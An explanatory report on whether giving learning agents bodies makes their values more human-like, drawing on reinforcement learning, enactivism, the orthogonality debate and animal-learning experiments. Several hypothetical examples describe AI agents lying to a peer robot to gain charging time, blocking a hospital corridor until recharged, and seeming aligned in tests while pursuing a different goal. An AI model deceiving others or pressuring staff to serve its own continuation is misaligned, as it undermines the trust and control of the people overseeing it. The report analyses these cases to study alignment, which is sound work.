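# Does physical embodiment make a learning agent's values more human-like?

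## What the question asks: bodies, values and human-likeness

A learning agent is a machine or program that acts, registers the results and changes its behaviour to get better ones. Some have bodies, such as a warehouse robot or an animated figure in a physics simulator. Researchers in robotics, cognitive science and neuroscience disagree about whether having a body affects what an agent comes to want. On one view, an agent would come to care about roughly what people care about if it moved through the same world, could run short of energy and be damaged as they can, and grew up in their company. On the other view, a body supplies only experience, and what an agent makes of that experience depends on the likes and dislikes it started with.

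Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) take a version of the first view in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, arguing that AI systems need something like the body's internal regulation before they can reach "human-level generalization and prosocial alignment". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, takes the second view in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on the site Read the Sequences, arguing that putting a computer in "a little baby body" and raising it in a human family would not make it kind. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "body", "values" and "human-like" can each mean several things.

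### How a reinforcement learner works

Many of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical score. Take a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. At each moment it is in some state: its position, its camera image, the charge in its battery. It chooses an action, such as turning left or slowing down. The world moves to a new state, and a rule called the reward function turns what just happened into a number, the reward. The robot's policy is its current way of choosing, a mapping from states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the robot can expect,

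$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The formula has no term for a body. Engineers usually count even the motors, wheels and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent includes only what it can change at will. They put the reward function outside the agent for the same reason. A designer can therefore change either the body or the reward function without changing the other.

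Here, a value is something an agent pursues or protects for its own sake across many situations. Reinforcement learning textbooks use "value" differently, to mean expected future reward. A value in this report's sense belongs to the trained agent, so it is distinct from the reward function used in training. It is also distinct from a skill, which is an ability the agent could use for many ends.

The values an agent learns in training often differ from the reward function used to train it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned "go to the corner" scores almost as well as one that has learned "go to the cheese". The difference shows only when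 somebody moves the cheese and the first mouse still runs skilfully to the empty corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

Suppose the best possible score in any maze is 1 and the worst is 0, and the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in a thousand. A corner-seeking mouse then loses at most a thousandth of a point on average. If training stops once the policy's average score is within a thousandth of the best, it cannot rule out that mouse.

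Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured what agents of this kind come to prefer. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, 12 on a single target and 96 on one target and then another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never met in training, and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training determined how they should choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as $\sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))$, where $\sigma$ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent preferred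 in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

An agent's preferences depended on its training history. Agents still preferred features of the first target after the second round of training, even when the second target had none of those features. All 108 agents had practised the same skill and had the same body, although a grey disc that can move up, down, left and right may not count as a body. These preferences are values only in a limited sense, and the experiment used one network design and one training method, with a single run per agent. It still shows, in a system simple enough to inspect, that agents with the same skill can have different values and that an agent's values can differ from what it was most recently rewarded for.

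### Two kinds of body

Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external from internal embodiment. External embodiment is having sensors and limbs through which an agent perceives and changes its surroundings. Internal embodiment is having bodily states, such as energy or damage, that the agent senses and must regulate. A person has both. In most factories, an industrial arm has only external embodiment, because it does not adjust what it does as it wears out.

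*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes internal variables that directly influence an agent's control from "passive telemetry", readings that do not. A robot whose battery gauge only writes to an engineer's log has telemetry but not yet a need for electricity. It has the beginnings of a need if a falling charge changes which actions it prefers.

Some writers use "internal embodiment" more loosely. Kadambi and colleagues define it at one point as the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. UCLA Health's press release on the 2026 version of their argument, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, lists uncertainty, processing load and confidence among the states an AI system might track. A chatbot could track all of these without any risk to itself, since low confidence does not wear it out or switch it off. Evidence about agents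 that can run down or break may not apply to agents that only monitor themselves, or vice versa.

Bodies can also be physical or simulated. Kadambi and colleagues count agents "in physical or virtual spaces" as embodied, while Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, reserve the term for agents that interact with a physical environment. Whether a body is physical doesn't determine whether the agent has needs, since a simulated creature can starve within its simulation and a real robot can have no needs. The same agent often has a simulated body first and a physical one later. *BFM-Zero* (2025), a control system for a humanoid robot, follows the common practice of training a policy in simulation and then moving it to the hardware. It also uses recordings of human movement to make the robot move more like a person, but this kind of human-likeness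 doesn't determine what the robot will use its movements for.

### Human-like is not the same as safe

Human-like values are values that resemble those people hold, including the selfish and aggressive ones. Human-compatible values are values that let people live safely with the agent, whether or not they resemble human ones. The desire for revenge is the clearest example of a value that is human-like but not human-compatible. People in every sort of society want to pay back an injury, even when doing so harms them, and a powerful machine with the same desire would be dangerous. A jealous machine would be nearly as dangerous. A machine that cared only about keeping out of people's way would be easy to live with, though quite unlike a person.

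Advocates of embodiment sometimes conflate human-likeness with safety. *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), a university news article about Kadambi and colleagues' work, titles its safety section "More Human-Like AI Will Be Safer AI". That would follow if a body brought only the agreeable human traits. But *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the human brain as predisposed towards both cruelty and kindness.

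In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Steven Byrnes proposes copying the innate drives behind human moral feeling into machines, but leaving out those behind schadenfreude, rage and lust for power. He thinks the drive behind picking fights can be separated from the drive behind compassion for friends, but allows that other good and bad drives may be inseparable. Fairness and jealousy might be such a pair. If so, removing jealousy would damage fairness, and it would be harder to get human-compatible values by copying human ones than the proposal suggests.

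### Three strengths of the claim

"Embodiment makes values more human-like" can mean that a body is sufficient for human-like values, is necessary for them, or contributes to them, and different evidence counts against each claim.

If having a body is sufficient for human-like values, every learning agent with a body will develop them. One clear exception would refute this, as long as everyone agreed beforehand on what a body includes. Without that agreement, a defender can always reply that the agent's body lacked something, such as skin or hunger. Each such reply narrows the claim towards "an agent that is human in every respect has human values".

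Necessity is the claim that no agent without a body has human-like values. Kadambi and colleagues come close to it when they call internal embodiment "required" for prosocial alignment. In their conclusion they repeat that safer, human-aligned models require modelling internal states, but they also make the much weaker claim that models able to simulate and understand embodiment "may reduce the risk" of harmful behaviour. A bodiless agent with human-like values would be evidence against necessity, but it would be hard to recognise because, as If Anyone Builds It points out, an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. An investigator would have to look beyond what the agent says to what it pursues in unfamiliar situations, including ones where it has to give something up to make the human-like choice. The answer could also differ from value to value, since an agent might need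 a body to have a taste for warm food but not to prefer keeping promises.

The weakest claim, that a body contributes, is the most plausible and the hardest to refute. A single agent can't refute it, so the test is to compare two sets of agents with the same reward function, the same learning method and as nearly as possible the same experience, where only one set has the bodily feature in question. The claim would lose its support if such comparisons kept showing that the feature made no difference to values, or that it changed them without making them more human-like.

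### Four things that arrive together

Comparisons of that kind are impossible with ordinary human beings, because a child comes with four things at once:

- sensors and limbs;
- bodily needs, such as food, warmth and rest;
- inherited reactions, the evolved responses that make some experiences pleasant, painful, frightening or easy to learn from before anyone has taught the child anything;
- an upbringing among people.

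Anyone who concludes that children develop human values because they have bodies is considering only one or two of the items on this list.

Needs and inherited reactions are the hardest to keep apart. An animal needs food in the sense that it dies without it. It is a separate fact that evolution built the animal to feel bad when it lacks food and good when it eats while hungry. Byrnes, in *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, describes the innate drives as the brain's reward function and traces all human desires back to them, including those for compassion and justice. If that is right, inherited reactions do for a child what the engineer's scoring rule does for a robot. The two kinds of embodiment would then affect values very differently, because adding sensors and limbs leaves the reward function entirely open, while making low charge count as bad settles part of it.

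Byrnes proposes that the right innate social instincts and the right life experience would together give a machine pro-social values, and argues that the experience alone would not. Living with people counts as an upbringing only if the robot changes in response to them. Kuehn and colleagues call an interaction reciprocal when each party's next state depends on the other's, and unilateral when only one party changes. They argue that most present robots learn nearly everything before they arrive and do not change afterwards, so the people around them do the adapting.

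### Two robots with one body

Suppose a hospital buys two delivery robots of the same model. They work the same corridors among the same people, and they learn by the same method. Both earn 10 points for a delivery. The first loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. The second instead loses 5 points for each person it startles.

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes for a delivery. The short route, through a crowded waiting room, takes 20 seconds and startles two people. The long route takes 40 seconds and startles nobody. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the first robot, which loses points for time, scores 10 − 2 = 8 on the short route and 10 − 4 = 6 on the long one, so it learns to go through the waiting room. The second, which loses points for startling people, scores 10 − 10 = 0 on the short route and the full 10 on the long one, so it learns to go round. Both may become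 good at predicting when a person is about to jump. The second robot would use that prediction to slow down, while the first may learn that people who jump also get out of the way, and so approach them faster from behind.

To show that these are values and not habits tied to one building, someone would have to test the robots elsewhere, such as in a library or a car park, much as Brown and Young did with their mazes. The second robot might have learned only to avoid waiting rooms, which would repeat the mouse's mistake. But if the difference between the robots carries over to the new places, they care about different things despite having the same bodily features. *BFM-Zero* describes a partial real counterpart, in which one physical humanoid carries out different tasks when prompted with different rewards, without retraining.

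The example of the two robots shows only that a body does not fix values. Both robots could still be considered fairly human-like, since some people are hurried and others considerate. But if a third robot of the same model earns points only for standing on blue floor tiles, it will learn to stand on them. Sensors, limbs and daily contact with people are therefore not sufficient for human-like values.

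The more serious objection is that none of these robots has anything of its own to look after. Their purposes came from an engineer, whereas an animal's purposes have something to do with staying alive. If the engineers also made a low battery and worn joints count as losses, the first two robots would share a value with each other and with people, since both would protect themselves. The hurried robot would slow down near anyone it might hit, because a collision could damage it, but it would still have no reason to avoid startling a person from a safe distance. If only the staff could recharge or repair it, it might learn to stay on good terms with them, or it might learn to block the corridor until somebody plugged it in. Which of these happens depends on how heavily the robot's needs weigh against the assigned reward, and on whether an agent that has to look after itself learns from this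 to care how others fare.

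## The philosophical argument that a shared world gives shared values

The complaint that an ordinary robot has nothing of its own to look after is central to enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains minds as part of what living bodies do to stay alive. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched the school with their book *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and its biology came from Varela's earlier work with Humberto Maturana on what makes a cell alive. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Ziemke worked out what enactivism implies for robots. Enactivists try to explain how anything can be good or bad for an agent at all, which leaves open whether what is good for the agent would resemble what people value.

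### How a living body comes to have norms

A norm here is a standard by which things go well or badly for the agent itself. The philosopher Hans Jonas, a major influence on enactivists, looked for the origin of norms by comparing animals with a target-seeking torpedo. Both sense things and steer, but a torpedo is still a torpedo when its guidance is switched off, whereas an animal whose metabolism stops is soon only a carcass. Jonas wrote that an organism has to keep going because "to be going is its very existence". He concluded that anything that lasts only by renewing itself is concerned at least with carrying on.

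Maturana and Varela described this renewal more exactly and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. Chemical reactions inside a cell make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules from drifting apart. A system is autopoietic if its parts keep regenerating the network of processes that makes them and also separate the system from its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and relies on other firms for its machines.

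Autopoiesis supplies only a crude norm, by which everything that doesn't destroy the cell is equally fine. A well-fed cell and a cell five minutes from starvation are both alive, so by this standard neither is better off. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, therefore added the condition of adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, at least when it is near them, and it acts to reverse movement towards them.

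Suppose a cell survives as long as its energy store stays above 20 units, and the store is at 30 and falling by 2 units a minute. A cell that is merely robust tolerates the fall for five minutes and then dies. An adaptive cell detects the fall and changes what it does, perhaps by swimming until it finds more sugar, so the store levels off before reaching 20. It can do this by responding to how much effort it takes to stay within its limits, without any picture of the outside world. For the adaptive cell, more sugar is better than less, and a fall at 30 units is more urgent than the same fall at 90. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way a living thing treats events as good or bad for its own continuation.

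The step from self-renewal to concern is doubtful. A candle flame also lasts only by drawing in fresh material, but nobody thinks it cares whether it goes out. Requiring adaptivity excludes the flame, which does nothing to correct a shortage of wax, but a critic can still ask why self-regulation should amount to caring. Froese and Ziemke concede that a precarious existence doesn't logically entail a meaningful perspective. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent the whole theory is.

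### Why enactivists deny norms to ordinary robots

Engineers have often tried to give robots motives by adding signals for them. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs, one meant to encode hunger and the other thirst. The inputs affect how the robot behaves. In their view, though, the second input means "thirst" only to the designer, and the robot just has a more complicated link between its sensors and its motors.

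Another of their examples is a robot that has to keep moving about a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must also stay on one half of the table. A robot that crossed the middle would then fail only by the experimenter's standard, because crossing makes no difference to the robot. They think the same is true of the other rules. Even if engineers made a low battery count as a loss for the hospital robots, the robots would fail only by the engineers' standard, because a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot and somebody can recharge it later.

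This test is much stricter than asking whether a falling charge changes what the robot does, and it tests something other than behaviour. A robot that protected its charge in every building it worked in, even when its deliveries suffered, would have a value in the sense used here, whether or not an enactivist agreed that the charge mattered to it. The effect on the people it pushed away from the socket would be the same either way.

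Froese and Ziemke propose two principles for building a machine that has its own goals. The machine must generate its own identity, as a cell does, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within limits. They call the first requirement the "hard problem" of enactive AI because the designer may have no direct influence on the agent. An engineer could only set up conditions in which an agent might form. That appears to rule out designing the agent by hand. It also rules out the common method of evolving robot controllers by computer, since someone must first specify what will evolve. Proposals by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and colleagues to give robots vulnerable bodies are less demanding, since an engineer would still build the body.

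If someone did build such a machine, it would have norms of its own, but nothing in the derivation implies that they would be human. A bacterium meets every condition in the derivation, and what matters to it is sugar and acidity. Froese and Ziemke hold that different ways of interacting with the world give rise to different meanings, so we should expect unfamiliar things to matter to a machine that assembled itself out of unfamiliar chemistry. Its makers could not design human concerns into it either, because the more they shaped its goals, the less those goals would be the machine's own.

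The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that for things to matter to a machine as they matter to us, its program would have to include "a model of a body very much like ours" and motivations like ours, which he thought hopeless in practice. Froese and Ziemke reply that a far simpler body could be enough for a perspective of some kind. Their reply leaves the engineering project possible, but it gives up the likeness to a human body and human motives that gave Dreyfus a reason to expect human concerns.

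### When one sense-maker meets another

An agent can be concerned with its own continued existence without being concerned for anyone else. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) extended enactivism to encounters between agents. Their simplest case is two people who meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both step back. Each wants to get past, but their attempts to do so prolong the encounter. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that an interaction can keep going even when neither person intends it to.

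Meanings can shift in the same way. De Jaegher and Di Paolo cite a conversation over a video link with a short delay. One speaker calls a presentation pretty good, takes the pause that follows for disagreement and adds "if you're into that kind of work". The other answers in the same lukewarm way. The second speaker may have liked the presentation just as much, but the two end up with a less favorable opinion than either brought to the conversation. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this process participatory sense-making: by coordinating what they do, people change what things mean to each of them.

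If agents form some of their values in this way, an agent that lives with people might pick up theirs, provided it responds to them from moment to moment. Infants seem to need such responsiveness. In an experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen, babies played happily with their mothers over a live video link but became upset when the live video was replaced with a recording from a few minutes earlier. The mother in the recording was just as expressive, but she was no longer responding to the baby. However, the babies' distress depended on a disposition they brought to the experiment, and a robot without that disposition could detect the same mismatch and be indifferent to it.

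People can also coordinate well without goodwill. De Jaegher and Di Paolo observe that two people in a furious argument can time their turns very well. Their definition of social interaction requires each party to remain autonomous, so when a torturer breaks the victim's autonomy, the encounter stops being social and the victim becomes something like a tool. But the definition only classifies the encounter and doesn't give the torturer a reason to stop.

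In *Emotion and ethics*, Colombetti and Torrance (2009) try to extend participatory sense-making to morality. They object that the main ethical theories focus on whether an individual produces the best results, follows the right rules or has the right character, and they want moral appraisal to cover interactions too. For example, whether a conversation between a creationist and a Darwinist turns hostile or cordial often depends more on how it unfolds than on what either planned. Even the two people in the corridor have a small moral interaction, since neither shoves the other aside or treats the other as an aggressor.

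In Colombetti and Torrance's account, the strangers already share rules about personal space, which could explain that restraint, and their meeting reaffirms and reinterprets those rules. Without them, the heavier of two agents might push the other aside. Colombetti and Torrance leave open how such face-to-face encounters relate to a society's wider norms, and they present their approach as a supplement to existing ethical theories.

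Varela's book on ethics, *Ethical Know-How*, has a similar gap. Varela thought morality was more a matter of immediate responses, such as running to help at the scene of an accident, than of following principles. But someone who runs to help must already be disposed to help, and a thief could act just as quickly and with as little thought. According to Colombetti and Torrance, the ethical side of Varela's work, including the treatment of compassion in *The Embodied Mind*, draws on Eastern traditions of mindfulness, which aim to transform how people experience the world. If compassion takes that kind of practice, having a human body and living among humans don't reliably produce it even in humans.

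### From shared conditions to shared morality

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, draws the conclusion that enactivists stop short of. A philosopher at Williams College, Cruz thinks that fears about machines with alien values are overstated, and that building a truly intelligent machine will bring a broadly human moral outlook with it "as a kind of conceptual inevitability". The argument runs as follows:

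1. An AI that is intelligent in the full sense in which people are must have a body.
2. An agent with a body lives among finite resources, needs to coordinate with others to do as well as it can, and depends on shared tools, knowledge and culture.
3. These conditions are the foundations of morality, because they create the need for it and shape what it is like.
4. So the values of such AIs will probably vary no more than human values do.

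To support the claim that intelligence needs a body, Cruz cites research in embodied cognition, which studies thinking as something that involves the body and its surroundings. A leech's nervous system, for instance, produces working swimming movements when the animal is in water, but not when an experimenter isolates the nervous system from most of the body. Cruz admits that some famous findings in this field have failed to replicate, including one that holding a pencil in the mouth to force or prevent a smile changes how funny people find cartoons. Embodied cognition, as he describes it, is mainly a view about how evolved minds work and how best to study them. Its supporters don't claim that thinking requires a body, so their research doesn't establish that an intelligent machine must have one.

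Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, defends a related claim, that agency requires a sense of embodiment, because an agent has to sense and manipulate the world it inhabits. Miller accepts that a program can be a limited agent within a simple game, but holds that current AI cannot achieve a human-like ability to work across many domains. Language models without bodies have since become much more general, which makes it harder to argue that high-level ability requires a body, but does not affect the narrower claim that acting on the physical world requires some means of doing so.

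Cruz does not require a physical body, and writes in a footnote that perceiving and thinking about the world as if embodied would be equivalent for his purposes. An enactivist who ties norms to a precarious existence could hardly agree, since a program that represents itself as having a body need not be at risk of anything. The concession also makes Cruz's argument depend less on the body and more on the circumstances that embodied agents face.

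### What scarcity, partners and culture can teach

Scarcity does force agents to take account of one another. Cruz says that when two agents need the same thing, the possible outcomes include conflict, deception, division of the resource and a change of goal. But an agent can take account of another without sharing its values, as people do with burglars.

Suppose two hospital robots share a charger that is free for 60 minutes, and each counts only its own minutes of charge. If they split the time, each gets 30. If one falsely reports that its battery is almost empty, the other gives way and the liar gets 50, a gain of 20. If the other robot discovers the lie, it refuses to give way the next day, which costs the liar 30. With a probability $p$ of discovery, lying changes the liar's expected total by

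$$20 - 30p$$

minutes, so it pays whenever $p$ is below two thirds. At $p = 0.9$ the robot does better by being honest, since a lie would cost it 7 minutes on average. At $p = 0.5$ a lie gains it 5. The bodies, the shortage and the company are the same in both cases. A robot that behaved honestly in the first case would be protecting its own charge, and its honesty would disappear along with the risk of discovery. Honesty would be a value only if the robot kept to it in the second case too. The shortage gives it no reason to.

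Cruz's claim about coordination has a similar weakness, which he comes close to stating. He writes that there would be no need for values of the relevant kind in a world where an individual could achieve all its desires alone. It follows that the pressure towards shared values weakens as an agent depends less on others. Cruz replies to a version of this worry by saying that a machine with a faster and less biased mind would still face other constraints. It would, but those constraints need not include dependence on people. A machine that could repair itself, or that worked mainly with copies of itself, would have to coordinate with others, but those others might never be human. Coordination within a group also does not require treating outsiders well, since people have long coordinated well within their own group while treating strangers much worse.

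A shared culture does not guarantee shared values, because an agent can understand a norm without holding it. Cruz argues that an AI living in a human culture must be receptive to its norms of co-existence to seem intelligent there. But a con artist is also highly receptive to norms of trust, in the sense that he knows exactly what they lead other people to do.

Kuehn and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that a robot would pick up a culture just by being present. They cite a study of hospitals in which physicians used the handwriting and wear on paper record cards to make decisions about patients and organise their care. Nobody had designed the cards to carry that information. Staff had developed habits around the cards, and these kept changing, so a robot that stopped learning before it arrived would fall behind. If enough such robots went into use, Kuehn and colleagues expect people's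 ways of working to converge on whatever suited the robots, an effect they call "steamrolling". Humans and machines would then have more in common because the humans had adapted to the machines.

They regard real co-existence as a goal for engineers. Their definition requires reciprocal interaction, and it requires that in the long run both the human and the robot judge the situation to be at least as good as it would have been without the robot. If sharing a world were enough to meet these requirements, engineers wouldn't need to aim for them.

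### The orthogonality thesis

Cruz's main opponent is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2012 orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to find effective means to an end, which could serve any end, even "sand-grain-counting or paperclip maximizing". He adds that agents with very different final goals would still tend to want some of the same means, such as more resources and better minds, a tendency he calls instrumental convergence. This similarity could set agents against each other, since two agents that both want steel for different purposes would compete for it.

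Cruz accepts that an intelligent agent with bizarre goals is logically possible, but denies that we can infer much from this about the agents people will actually build. He objects that Bostrom imagines an agent reasoning without any goals supplied by its body or the society around it. Real agents reason under conditions that existed before they began, and Cruz expects those conditions to lead them towards a morality like ours.

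The first half of this reply is right. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't give the probability that a particular training method will produce a paperclip maximiser, so a critic of Cruz would be wrong to cite it as proof of danger.

The conditions that Cruz lists aren't enough to give an agent human-like values, however, because a paperclip maximiser could meet them all. If its body were a factory, it would have to compete with other buyers for a finite supply of steel. It would depend on suppliers, drivers and electricians, so it would learn to negotiate and to keep most of its contracts. It would use human language, law and accounting, and know what its neighbours resent. All this would change how it made paperclips, perhaps for the better as long as it needed its neighbours' cooperation, but its final goal would still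 be paperclips. Cruz's conditions limit how an agent can pursue its goals, but he needs them to limit which goals it has. A body that supplied goals of its own, such as avoiding damage and keeping itself powered, would add to the original one. The factory might then want to protect itself as well, but that wouldn't make it care about its electricians' wellbeing.

### Whether an alien mind would count as intelligent

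Cruz could answer that the paperclip factory isn't intelligent in his sense. He says a mind too far from ours "will not seem like intelligence to us", and that an AI that made moral judgments without bodily reactions such as disgust, or simulations of them, would strike people as "off". He ranks dogs second only to humans in open-ended intelligence, ahead of bonobos and dolphins, largely because they fit so well into human social life.

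If fitting into human moral life is part of what "intelligent" means, then the thesis is true by definition and doesn't help us predict what kinds of machines engineers will build. They could still build a machine that planned, invented and persuaded better than any person in pursuit of an alien goal. Cruz would call this "goal directed cleverness" rather than "intelligence", but it is enough for Bostrom's worry to apply.

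On a more generous reading, the claim is a factual one. Developers want machines that people can understand and work with, so they may reject those that seem off and keep those that seem companionable. That could well narrow the range of machines in use, but the narrowing would come from the developers' choices, and they could select chatbots as easily as robots. They would also be selecting for how a machine seems, and a machine can seem companionable in tests for many reasons, just as the corner-seeking mouse seemed to be seeking cheese until someone moved the cheese.

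Even if Cruz were right about the range of values, the resulting machines would be human-like but not necessarily human-compatible. He says they would behave morally only in the way people do, which is unreliably, and that a machine with no appropriate selfishness would also seem off. Human values vary enough to include those of tyrants, and Cruz doesn't discuss what would happen if a machine with values close to a tyrant's were also much more capable than any person.

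The foundations are also not enough to produce the values that people most hope a machine would share. Termites have finite food, coordinate closely and live in mounds that earlier termites built, yet they have developed nothing much like human morality. Cruz compares his view with moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces human moral intuitions to six sources, including care, fairness and loyalty. On that theory, compassion grew out of the evolution of parental care. Cruz concedes that engineers need not build AIs that start out helpless and need parents, and that AIs may therefore lack the theory's particular foundations. He considers his own conditions more basic. They may be, but an agent could live with scarcity, partners and culture all its life without ever coming to care when a child is hurt.

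## Evolutionary psychology: what experience can teach depends on inherited reactions

Evolutionary psychologists explain human motives by asking which inherited tendencies helped people's ancestors survive and raise children. Their work supports part of each view about embodiment. Infection, injury, scarce food and helpless infants explain much of what people want. But those problems shaped human motives over thousands of generations, so a child inherits reactions that a robot facing the same problems would lack unless somebody built them in.

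### Common problems and common motives

Moral foundations theory, which Cruz compares with his own view, links each source of moral feeling to a recurring problem that human ancestors faced. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who developed the theory with colleagues, traces care to the need to protect infants, fairness to the exchange of favours with people who might not return them, and loyalty to competition between groups. In his account, respect for authority comes from life in hierarchies, and the love of liberty from the need to resist bullies. The sense that some things are pure and others defiling comes from the danger of catching diseases from corpses, waste and spoiled food, so a creature that couldn't fall ill would have had little use for disgust.

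Compassion illustrates how a bodily problem can produce a motive. Human babies can't feed or defend themselves for years. Suppose that parents who find a baby's crying distressing raise an average of 2.2 children to adulthood, that other parents raise 2, and that children inherit their parents' reaction. If the two lines start equal in number, the first outnumbers the second by more than 100 to 1 after 50 generations, since $1.1^{50}$ is about 117. This happens without any parent having to work out that babies need help. Seal pups and big-eyed cartoon animals also trigger the reaction, although it did not evolve for them, and Haidt thinks compassion for strangers grew from it.

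A robot would face some of these problems, but the population in the example changed only because some parents left fewer descendants. A robot that learns within its own lifetime doesn't go through that kind of selection. Engineers could imitate it by copying the robots that did best and scrapping the rest, but they would have to decide what counts as doing best.

Haidt regards the moral foundations as a first draft that upbringing revises. Much of the evidence for the theory comes from questionnaires and people's judgments about imagined cases, but an adult's answers reflect both what they inherited and what they learned. Psychologists can separate the two better by giving learners the same experience and seeing whether they all learn the same thing.

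Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, expect that they will not. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) describe the mind as "packed with content-rich adaptive problem-solving systems", each of which responds to its own kind of cue. On this view, people learn a great deal, but through many specialised mechanisms that evolved to pick up particular things.

### What a rat can learn from being ill

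In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats lick a spout that gave sweetened water and set off a light and a noise. They made some of the rats ill with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. When they later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided mainly the sweet taste, and the rats that had been shocked avoided mainly the light and noise. These results contradicted the belief, held by many psychologists in the mid-twentieth century, that the laws of learning were the same for every signal and every outcome.

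This crossover implies that the strength of learning depends on the pairing of signal with outcome, not just on how noticeable the signal is and how unpleasant the outcome is. Suppose the strength of an aversion were simply the signal's noticeability multiplied by the outcome's unpleasantness. Among the ill rats, the outcome was equally unpleasant for both signals, so the taste must have been more noticeable than the light and noise. But the same reasoning applied to the shocked rats makes the light and noise more noticeable than the taste, which is a contradiction.

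The original experiment had no control groups, according to Michael Domjan, a psychologist who spent years fixing its flaws. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) describes one serious alternative explanation for its results. Illness makes rats wary of new tastes for a while, and a shock makes them wary of new lights and sounds, even if they haven't learned to connect the two. Domjan and Van Miller therefore exposed rats once to either a light or a sweet taste, then gave them lithium to make them ill, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day they gave lithium to the rats they had shocked, and shocks to the rats they had made ill. Every rat outside the control groups had now experienced both, and the only difference was which had followed the light or taste. Four days later, rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before a shock and a taste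 that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to connect the light with illness or the taste with a shock.

An adult rat might still have learned from eating that tastes predict stomach trouble, so Domjan and a colleague repeated the experiment with one-day-old rats. The pups' eyes and ears had not opened, so the researchers replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. The pups learned to avoid a taste after illness and the cardboard after a shock, but not the other way round. This is good evidence that rats inherit the bias, though Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen published studies have used the complete design.

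Other species learn something different from the same illness. In 1971 Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and bobwhite quail water with a distinctive flavour or colour, then made them ill half an hour later with a drug. After one such experience, both species avoided water with the same flavour. The quail also avoided water that had only the same dark colour, and colour affected them even more than taste did. The rats did not learn to avoid the colour. Quail have better colour vision than rats, which could explain part of the difference. But rats can learn from what they see, as the shocked rats did when they avoided the light.

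### What a monkey can learn by watching

A robot growing up in a household would learn much of what to avoid by watching people, and monkeys can learn this way too. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) used 22 laboratory-reared monkeys with no experience of snakes or flowers. They filmed two other monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the film to make the same reaction seem to be caused by a smaller toy snake in one version and by artificial flowers in another.

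Each monkey watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after these sessions, Cook and Mineka put a treat behind an object and timed how long the monkey took to reach over it, up to a minute. At first the monkeys reached quickly over both snakes and flowers. Afterward, the monkeys in the snake group hesitated much longer and showed more distress, while those in the flower group reached over the flowers as readily as before.

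A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each monkey saw the actors react fearfully to one toy and calmly to the other. Monkeys that saw the actors fear the crocodile learned to fear it, but those that saw them fear the rabbit learned to fear neither toy. If being upset by the films were enough to make the crocodile frightening, the second group would have feared it too. In a companion study, monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as fast as they learned to use snakes, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

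The monkeys were not born afraid of snakes, since they happily reached over them at the start. They inherited a readiness to learn the fear, but became afraid only after a demonstration. Cook and Mineka couldn't tell what triggers this readiness, which might be a match to a stored template of a snake or some simpler feature. *Understanding animal fears*, a survey study, found that how unpredictable people thought an animal was accounted for 98% of the variation in how much they feared different animals. Unpredictability could explain a good deal about people's fears, but it seems less able to explain the monkeys' fear, because a rubber snake that lies still is quite predictable.

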